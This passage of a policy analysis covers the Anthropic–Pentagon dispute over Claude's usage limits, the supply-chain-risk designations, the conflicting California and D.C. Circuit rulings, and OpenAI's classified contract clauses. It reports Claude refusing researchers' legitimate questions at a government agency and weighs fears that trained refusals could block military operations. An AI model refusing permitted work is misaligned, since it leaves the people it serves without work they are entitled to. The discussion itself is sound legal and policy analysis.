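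Congress could therefore remove much of the case for the surveillance limit by requiring agencies to get a warrant before using data they buy, and better test results could do the same for the limit on weapons. But Anthropic has not publicly named a failure rate it would accept. Without one, the Pentagon could not know what evidence would persuade Anthropic to lift the weapons limit. Khlaaf and West criticise safety claims that give no threshold, and their criticism also applies when a company says a system is not yet reliable enough.

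### From negotiation to designation

Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The district court found that their private negotiations were consistently respectful, but other officials were harsher in the press. One told Axios that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing it to remove Claude. Fortune (2026) also reported the threat on 21 February.

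Hegseth met Amodei three days later, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and, by Anthropic's account, said he would love to work with the company. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

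At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

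The formal designations, under two different statutes, were dated 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to DW, he soon said publicly that there was no active negotiation. If his email was sincere, the two sides may have been closer to agreement than either side's public statements suggested.

### The Pentagon's argument against supplier conditions

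The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Trump wrote that this decision belonged to the commander-in-chief and the people he appointed. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael objected that a company cannot sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing the department's work (quoted in a Fortune profile, 2026).

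In a podcast transcribed by the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, Michael compared Claude to an aircraft. He said that when the Pentagon buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the manufacturer does not tell it where to fly. The comparison is stronger against the surveillance limit than against the limit on autonomous weapons, because aircraft manufacturers do set safe limits on speed and altitude. But an air force can decide to exceed those limits in an emergency, whereas Anthropic wanted a ban that the Pentagon could not override.

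Officials also argue that troops cannot depend on a supplier that might fail them during an operation. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael feared a rogue developer might "poison the model", and SecurityWeek reported that he wanted a partner on autonomous systems who would not "wig out in the middle". His memorandum claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. That was wrong, since Anthropic has no access to a deployed model, and the government backed away from the claim.

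Michael's concern is more plausible before delivery, when Anthropic could train refusals into the model. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this concern in September when it upheld one of the two designations. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the court thought it reasonable to worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected.

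Tests that would reveal frequent refusals could still miss rare ones. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 trials has about a one in ten chance of seeing a wrongful refusal. But the same problem affects every developer's models. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its distrust of the company.

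Michael has also claimed that the values Anthropic trains into Claude could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. The Pentagon could test this by giving Claude and its rivals the same design problems. Until it publishes such a comparison, officials' praise for Claude before the dispute is better evidence of how well it worked.

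Conditions can also be a burden when nobody intends to break them. The official who spoke to Axios said that the two limits left a considerable grey area and the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with Anthropic. Writing on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

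CDR Salamander compares Anthropic's terms to the rules that allied governments imposed on their troops in Afghanistan, where he served at the headquarters in Kabul. In one district, he says, only 100 of the 2,500 allied soldiers could take part in combat. Staff had to plan every operation around such rules. Anthropic's two exclusions are easier to remember than dozens of national rules, but planners still need to know exactly what each one covers.

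### The missile and the telephone call

Michael's most vivid example is a Chinese hypersonic missile that the military has two minutes to shoot down. He says he asked Anthropic's representatives what would happen if the military needed Claude for this, and they told him to call them. In a court declaration, he similarly stated that Anthropic's leaders had said at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025 that officials would have to phone in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

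Anthropic says it never asked for a role in approving operations. In its March statement, it added that no private company should be involved in operational decisions. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy, and interpreted Michael's story as describing an offer to allow exceptions.

If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic made a serious mistake by trying to be flexible. A flat ban keeps a developer out of operations, but it might prevent the military from defending itself. An exception that requires a phone call allows the defence, but it involves the company in the kind of decision that Amodei says belongs to the military. The two sides could have avoided both problems by agreeing in advance that the ban did not cover defences against incoming missiles or drones. Michael says Anthropic's representatives thought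 they could work on such an arrangement for drone swarms.

### Whether the law already bars these uses

Officials also said Anthropic's limits were unnecessary, because law and policy already ruled out what the company feared. Michael repeated in November that there must be "appropriate human judgment at every level". The officials were partly right, because existing law and Directive 3000.09 restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons.

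But the law lets agencies buy the data that Amodei described, and the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. If the rules did bar both uses, a contract that repeated them would have placed few new limits on the Pentagon. The Pentagon may have resisted because it objected to a supplier setting terms, or because it feared disputes about what the terms meant. Its resistance does not show that it planned to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and there is no public evidence of such a plan.

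### Two exceptions or 25 pages of restrictions

The two sides also disagree about how much Anthropic refused to do. Amodei has described two narrow exceptions. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also prevent the Pentagon from using Claude for battlefield management or weapons development, according to a report that Freedom Bunker (2026) reposted. He argued that such terms are a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain because its suppliers include weapons makers. He had said on the podcast that he found 25 pages of restrictions when he took over the Pentagon's AI work and read the contracts.

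Much of this disagreement seems to arise because the accounts describe different dates. Anthropic acknowledges in its brief that the policy in force before the negotiations banned the two uses "among other things", so Michael may well have found many pages of restrictions in 2025. The district court found that Anthropic then agreed to drop most of them. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei offered to keep Claude available on these wider terms for as long as the Pentagon needed it. Michael's November description of what Anthropic was offering appears to have been out of date by then.

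It could still be right about some contractors. Companies that buy the ordinary version of Claude accept a stricter usage policy than the Pentagon did, and Michael complained about the effect on the Pentagon's suppliers as well as on the Pentagon.

Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons may also cover more than its name suggests. Software that distinguishes incoming drones from decoys and fires a laser at the drones without a human decision is a fully autonomous weapon. Building it is weapons development, and coordinating several of them is battlefield management. An engineer might reasonably ask whether the ban would rule out using Claude to write or test the code. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) reproduces the Pentagon's list of uses for generative AI, which includes command and control, weapons development and autonomous systems. Disputes about the ban's scope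 would therefore have affected work that the Pentagon was already planning.

### Removing Claude during a war

In February 2026 Anthropic was very hard to replace. The official who spoke to Axios admitted that the other developers were "just behind" in specialised government work. According to Scientific American, the Pentagon had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Users who had learned how Claude tends to fail would have to learn the faults of a new model. Stanley said in March that even starting the transition in the Iran operations would take more than a month.

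Trump's six-month deadline passed on 27 August, and the 180-day deadline in a Pentagon memorandum of 5 March passed on 1 September. On 10 September, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Michael had confirmed that 90 per cent of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic, so about a tenth seems to have remained after both deadlines. In November Michael said it had not been hard to stop using Claude. But when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon still used it at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", which leaves open the possibility that it was used for other work.

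These events are evidence against the idea that a developer can protect its conditions by being hard to replace. In the simple bargaining model, the cost of switching, *s*, was high, yet the Pentagon accepted it in the middle of a war. Either its dislike of the conditions, *c*, was even greater, or it wanted to discourage other suppliers from setting conditions, a motive the model leaves out. Michael said on the podcast that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one supplier and that he needed time to bring in others, which supports the view that Anthropic's leverage depended on having no rivals.

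Anthropic did better where it had something its rivals lacked. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The district court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Michael treated Mythos as "a separate national security moment". The government was willing to set aside its distrust of Anthropic to get a capability it badly wanted, but there is no sign that Anthropic gained any influence over military use in return.

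### How far Anthropic influenced the Pentagon

Anthropic's limits were part of its terms for more than a year before the Pentagon objected. This gives supporters of participation modest evidence of influence. Michael suggested on the podcast that perhaps nobody in the Biden administration had read the contracts. If he was right, officials had accepted the limits without being persuaded of anything. The limits also banned uses that, as far as is known, nobody wanted Claude for at the time.

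Most of the publicly known concessions in the negotiations came from Anthropic. It gave up most of its restrictions, while the Pentagon kept demanding permission for all lawful uses. The draft that Michael called "very close" may have contained some concession from the Pentagon, but neither side signed it.

The most puzzling part of the dispute is that the Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability, since Michael said he wanted a partner who would work with him on autonomy. Perhaps the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude in weapons during the research, and Anthropic wanted to see the results before giving it. The account of the offer comes from Amodei, and the Pentagon has not publicly explained why it did not accept. The research might have produced the failure rates and test methods that both sides lacked, and it would have been a better reason for Anthropic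 to take part than the contract terms were.

### Whether the refusal changed other suppliers' terms

Before Anthropic refused, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for unclassified Pentagon work, according to the official who spoke to Axios in February. The official said that one of them had also accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work, and that the others were more flexible than Anthropic. But the official was trying to pressure Anthropic and had reason to make it look isolated.

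OpenAI's 27 February agreement nevertheless set limits similar to Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get these terms, because it drew public attention to both uses and left the Pentagon in urgent need of another supplier for classified work. But OpenAI might have obtained them anyway. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff.

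A draft of OpenAI's contract from before 26 February would be the best evidence of whether Anthropic's refusal made a difference. If the draft lacked the limits and the signed version contained them, the refusal probably affected at least the wording.

The government's punishment of Anthropic gave other suppliers a reason not to set limits of their own. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, and the company told the district court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood. Trade associations told the same court that their members feared being treated the same way without warning. A supplier that refuses a military use now risks losing its other customers as well as the Pentagon's business. Anthropic could survive this because it had many private customers and could pay for two lawsuits,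 but a start-up that sells mainly to the Pentagon probably could not.

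## Court rulings and bills in Congress on conditions of use

The Pentagon used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. In 2026 it won in California, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and lost in Washington, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The facts were much the same in both cases, and the results differed mainly because Congress had defined supply-chain risk differently in the two laws.

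### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Congress passed the law that became § 3252 because it feared that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through the equipment it bought. Under this law, a supply-chain risk exists when "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. In its 2012 instructions on applying the law, the Pentagon had in mind foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A typical case would be a foreign spy agency persuading a manufacturer to hide a fault in a military radio.

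Under § 3252 the secretary can exclude a supplier from systems used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces or operating weapons. He cannot exclude it from other agencies' work or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it. Before excluding a supplier, he must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which other measures he considered.

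Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts. Mondaq's legal analysis, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, says the section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The act requires an agency to follow certain procedures before it excludes a supplier. Nobody had shown that Anthropic sabotaged anything, so the case in Washington depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate".

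### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under § 3252 was unlawful. Emil Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to "an operational veto" and so met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin replied that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government also suggested that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage. She found no basis for that fear and wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

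The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law and its own regulations required. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but Judge Lin found no sign that anyone had considered them. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The regulations required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

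She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for them. Much of the evidence came from officials. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

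The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had said nothing in public. Judge Lin was not persuaded, partly because the two limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Lin pointed out that, by this reasoning, Anthropic would have faced the designation even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

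Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by not giving it a chance to answer the accusations first. Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to deployed models. Lin set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Thayer, who supports the Pentagon's position, disagreed with the ruling but accepted Lin's point that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security".

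Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers. Her ruling protected Anthropic from unlawful punishment but did not require the military to accept either limit.

### The appeals court's ruling

In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

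On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Republican presidents had nominated all three.

Katsas held that § 4713 did not require the government to show a hostile motive. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that he accepted Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that meaning, a developer manipulates a model whenever it trains it to refuse a task. The conservative news site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon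 in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas therefore called such manipulation by Anthropic a "certainty" rather than just a risk. Anthropic's lack of access to a model after delivery did not matter, because it trains the refusals in beforehand.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because § 3252 refers to an adversary and § 4713 does not. Henderson thought that § 4713, like § 3252, required malicious intent. She argued that the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

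The wording gives each side some support. Congress wrote "any person" in the later law, which suggests that it wanted to cover more than enemies. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and lawyers often interpret a general word in light of the specific ones before it. The majority's reading could also cover much ordinary engineering. For example, an aircraft manufacturer may deliberately limit what a pilot can do by programming the flight computer to ignore a command that would stall the plane. The air force presumably wants that limit and so doesn't treat it as a supply-chain risk. Katsas wrote of functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary", so the military's own view of what it needs matters a great deal.

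The court also deferred to the government on the facts. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

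The majority's treatment of procedure is harder to defend. Mondaq reports that the Pentagon had not followed the steps that § 4713 requires before an exclusion, but that the court considered this harmless. According to Anthropic's petition, the court's reason was that following them "would not have affected" the secretary's decision. That reasoning makes hearing the other side matter less when an official has already firmly made up his mind. Judge Lin had rejected a similar argument under § 3252 because fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

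### The evidence about refusals and an operation

According to Steptoe, the majority based its finding partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at an agency, apparently the CDC, that was using the commercial version. The episode shows that Claude's training can obstruct legitimate government work in ways that users don't expect. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to refuse less often and the Pentagon tested before use. A better measure would be how often Claude Gov refused realistic military requests in those tests. In the California case, the government offered no evidence that its tests would have missed a problem.

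According to Steptoe, the majority's other evidence is that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate Claude's terms of use. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement of 26 February that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". RedState links the concerns to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, and press reports that Anthropic itself had filed in court also identified the capture as the operation.

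The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had been more cautious. It found that the evidence did not show what an Anthropic executive meant by questioning the operation, and that Amodei had assured the Pentagon the company did not object.

These accounts could both be true if an executive raised a doubt that the company did not adopt as its position. Amodei's statement would then be accurate about Anthropic's official view, although it left out something the Pentagon considered important. The appeals court may also have meant a different exchange, because Steptoe writes of a potential operation, while the press reported a question about a raid that had already happened. The exact words would probably settle the matter, but neither side has published them.

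The majority considered only whether the official's worry about the supplier's question was reasonable, and it could be reasonable even if he had misunderstood the question. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic actually objected to an operation.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's protections, that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation.

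The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is difficult to accept, because if the majority is right, an agency can exclude a domestic supplier for openly building limits into its product, and many AI models contain such limits.

Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases show the court is willing to do so, but the odds of a rehearing also depend on how many similar requests it turned down. As of late November the court had not announced a decision.

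Meanwhile, both rulings apply. The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts and out of contractors' work for it, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude. National Law Review tells contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement, while Mondaq says they have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. In October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

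### What a supplier can still refuse

After these rulings, a developer may still refuse a contract term and say why in public. The Pentagon may then buy from someone else, which neither court questioned. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon may also exclude the developer from other companies' military work.

This makes it more expensive for a developer to keep a condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a $100 million Pentagon contract and earns another $400 million from contractors who use its model in their Pentagon work. Refusing a term would cost it $100 million if it lost only the contract, but $500 million if the Pentagon also excluded it from the contractors' work. Anthropic told the California court that its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by between 50 and 100 per cent if all the government's measures stood. Lin's injunction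 should reduce the damage, because it stops the government from enforcing Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company.

The ruling also affects which kinds of limit a developer can safely use. A usage policy leaves the model able to do the forbidden task, so it is not obvious that a policy alone "manipulates" anything. A trained refusal changes what the model will do, and the majority treated that as manipulation. But on a classified network that the developer cannot see, a trained refusal is one of the few limits that can work without the customer's cooperation. Trained refusals are therefore the type of limit most exposed to exclusion under § 4713, even though they are the most likely to hold when the customer objects.

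A developer could reduce this risk by agreeing with the Pentagon in advance on each refusal it trains into the model, and by testing those refusals jointly. Officials would then know what the model would decline to do and would have little reason to call a refusal an unexpected failure. This would work for limits based on reliability, which the military may also want, but not when the Pentagon wants a use that the developer thinks is wrong.

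The rulings may also make developers more careful about asking questions. If Steptoe's account is right, something Anthropic said about an operation became evidence that the company was a risk. A developer that learns of a possible fault from a military operation needs to ask what happened, but its lawyers now have a reason to advise against asking. The participation argument depends on suppliers learning from military use and speaking up about it, so this caution could do serious harm even if no agency excludes another company.

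There is still a good case for the majority's caution. Judges are badly placed to estimate how likely a model is to fail in combat, and a secretary who ignored a real risk could get soldiers killed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the majority considered balancing the risks of new technology part of the secretary's responsibility. Chauncey Starr would have agreed that a public official, rather than the supplier, should weigh such risks. He also wanted the official to have a sound measurement of the risk, but Michael's four-page memorandum contained a basic mistake about how Claude works.

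### Limits set by law

The lawsuits support Brianna Rosen's argument that the dispute reflects a failure of governance, in which private usage policies substitute for missing public rules. After more than six months of litigation, neither court had decided whether the military may use AI to compile profiles of Americans or to select human targets without a person making the decision. The judges had ruled on procurement, procedure and speech, because those were the questions the law allowed Anthropic to raise.

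If Congress banned a use of AI, every contract that allows "any lawful use" would immediately stop allowing it, and no developer would have to negotiate for the limit as a condition of supply. Officials could not describe the ban as a company's veto. Their main argument is that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, which also supports letting Congress decide.

Writing such a law would still be difficult. To ban fully autonomous weapons, Congress would have to decide whether the ban covers systems that shoot down incoming missiles, the case over which Michael and Anthropic disagreed. In a surveillance law, it would have to address the personal data that agencies can now buy without a warrant. Neither law would cover software that recommends targets to an officer, the gap that most concerns Rosen, because such software is not an autonomous weapon. Congress could require testing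 of that software for its specific task before use, as President Biden's 2024 framework did for estimates of civilian casualties. A statutory requirement would also be harder to remove than the framework, which President Trump appears to have rescinded with a single memorandum.

A fixed ban might become outdated as models improve, and amending it could take years. Congress could give the ban an expiry date, or allow a use once an independent public body has confirmed that a system meets a set failure rate. A failure-rate test would suit the limit on weapons, which Anthropic bases on reliability, but it would suit the surveillance limit less well, because a more accurate model could make mass surveillance more intrusive.

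Congress could pass such rules in the annual defence authorization act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. It first enacted § 3252 as section 806 of the act for fiscal year 2011, and could use the act for fiscal 2027 or a later year in the same way. Congress could also settle the argument between Katsas and Henderson by stating in § 4713 whether a limit that a supplier openly declares counts as manipulation. An amendment saying that it does not would protect a developer from exclusion over its conditions, but the Pentagon could still buy from a company that sets none.

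Congress is also considering a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA. Such reports could help with outside checking by letting people other than the developer and the user learn about failures. However, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could report a fault found in its own tests but might never hear of one that appeared during a classified operation. To catch those failures, the law would have to require military users to report them too.

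Even a good reporting rule works only if someone reads the reports and objects to bad ones. Section 3252 already required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered before designating Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he sent committees six identical notices that did not discuss any, and Congress did not ask for more. The omission had consequences only because Anthropic could afford to sue.

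## OpenAI's classified contract and what its limits bind

In its agreement of 27 February 2026, OpenAI accepted the term that Anthropic had refused, letting the Pentagon use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it still kept three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores for citizens. Tech Policy Press found this perplexing, because the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons looked like the same demands that had just led the Pentagon to break with Anthropic.

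OpenAI's red lines are flat bans, but the contract clauses it published mostly ban a use only where existing law or policy already restricts it. How much the clauses bind the Pentagon depends on what those laws and policies require, who interprets them, and whether OpenAI's technical controls can stop a use that the wording allows.

### What the published clauses forbid

The contract begins by permitting all lawful purposes, subject to "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The protocols are the only part that could forbid a lawful use. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) object in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that no such protocols exist yet, and that it would be hard to argue the military could not write them itself.

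Under the next clause, the model "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Suppose the military wants OpenAI's model to guide a drone that looks for tanks of a certain type and attacks any it finds. The clause forbids the model from directing the drone alone only if a rule requires human control of such a drone. That rule already forbids the same thing, so the clause doesn't forbid anything that was previously allowed.

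Rules may also require human control in only a few cases. Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment but not for approval of each target, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it does not require "human control" of this drone. The word "independently" narrows the clause further. If the model chooses a tank as the target and an officer approves the choice in two seconds, the model has arguably not directed the weapon independently.

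The Pentagon decides, at least at first, whether a rule requires human control and whether someone has broken the clause. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". Tillipman notes that a supplier's remedies usually arrive months or years after the disputed use. Still, even if the clause only repeats existing rules, it makes a violation of Pentagon policy a breach of contract too, which gives OpenAI a reason to end the agreement that it would not otherwise have.

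The ban on automated decisions likewise covers only "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same laws and policies. If no law or policy requires an official to approve the decision to bar someone from a military base, the clause lets the model make it. None of the published clauses directly bans the kind of scoring system OpenAI gave as its example.

Another sentence says that under Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo rigorous testing before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld think this only describes the directive and promises nothing more. But courts generally try to give every sentence of a contract some effect, so a judge might treat "must" as a duty. The Pentagon would then owe OpenAI the testing even if officials waived the directive's own requirement. Neither the sentence nor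 the directive specifies how often a system may fail.

Under the clause on intelligence work, the Pentagon will handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, a presidential order on intelligence and its own directives. The clause bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which seems to allow constrained monitoring. Another sentence bans domestic police work except where the law permits it. Some of these rules are easier to change than others. Amending the Constitution is extremely difficult and Congress can amend the statutes, but a president can rewrite the order alone, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directives.

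### Whether the contract fixes the law of February 2026

OpenAI says this does not matter, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". If the government relaxed a rule, use of OpenAI's models would still have to meet the old standard. Someone on X asked Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law when the Pentagon acts. She replied that OpenAI "intended it to mean 'the law applicable at the time the contract is signed'".

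Howard and Versweyveld think the published words do not achieve this. They cite a 1996 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Winstar Corp.*, about savings banks whose contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes". The court held that this included later laws. Parties who want to fix the law at a certain date use a "freezing clause", which would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already had that effect. Experts Howard and Versweyveld consulted had never seen such a clause in a US government contract, and it is uncertain whether a court would enforce one against the government.

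Some of their other precedents are less convincing. In a 1911 case, a railway had promised a couple free passes for life, but Congress later banned free passes, which made it illegal to keep the promise. A looser directive on autonomous weapons would not make it illegal for the Pentagon to keep using OpenAI's model under the stricter rules, so a contract could probably hold the Pentagon to the 2023 text if it said so clearly. The published clauses don't say so clearly, because they give a date only for Directive 3000.09, and only in the sentence on testing. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, an analysis based on public and private sources, accepts that this date might preserve the 2023 version but considers the directive little practical barrier anyway.

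President Biden's 2024 ban on removing human control from critical nuclear decisions was in force when OpenAI signed its contract, but President Trump appears to have rescinded it in June. The ban may still apply to OpenAI's models if the contract fixed the law as it stood at signing. Otherwise, the protection depends on whatever other rules the Pentagon has kept. Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, which could raise the same question about conventional weapons. Nobody outside the two parties to the contract could say with confidence which version governs OpenAI's work.

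### The March amendments

*A Tale of Three Contracts* reports that OpenAI negotiated its agreement in about three days and had to revise it almost at once. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) reports that about 70 OpenAI employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter in solidarity with Anthropic. Tillipman counts hundreds of signatories from OpenAI and Google, and says that a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could make lawful surveillance possible. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told staff OpenAI had tried to calm the dispute but that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

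On 2 March OpenAI published two additions. One says that, in line with applicable laws, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other says that the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through personal data it buys from companies.

The addition about bought data is the part of the published wording most likely to forbid something the law permits. Mulligan had written on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse commercial data at scale, but The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) shows that this was wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved it.

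Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called the new language an improvement if the Pentagon applies it in good faith. *A Tale of Three Contracts* reproduces his comments on how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around it. The lawyer could argue that "surveillance" has its technical meaning from intelligence law, which covers intercepting communications but not analysing data the government has bought. The lawyer could add that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York might count as neither. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, which is a reason to check his argument.

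His point about "surveillance" seems weaker than his point about single searches. The second addition expressly mentions bought data, and the lawyer's definition would leave those words with almost no effect. His point about single searches is harder to answer because OpenAI has published no definition of tracking or monitoring.

The word "intentionally" creates another gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts, and the answer includes detailed profiles of 300 Americans. The analyst did not intend to monitor them, but the Pentagon now has the profiles. Tillipman warns that the exception "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract counts such foreseeable by-products as domestic surveillance or has a procedure for handling them.

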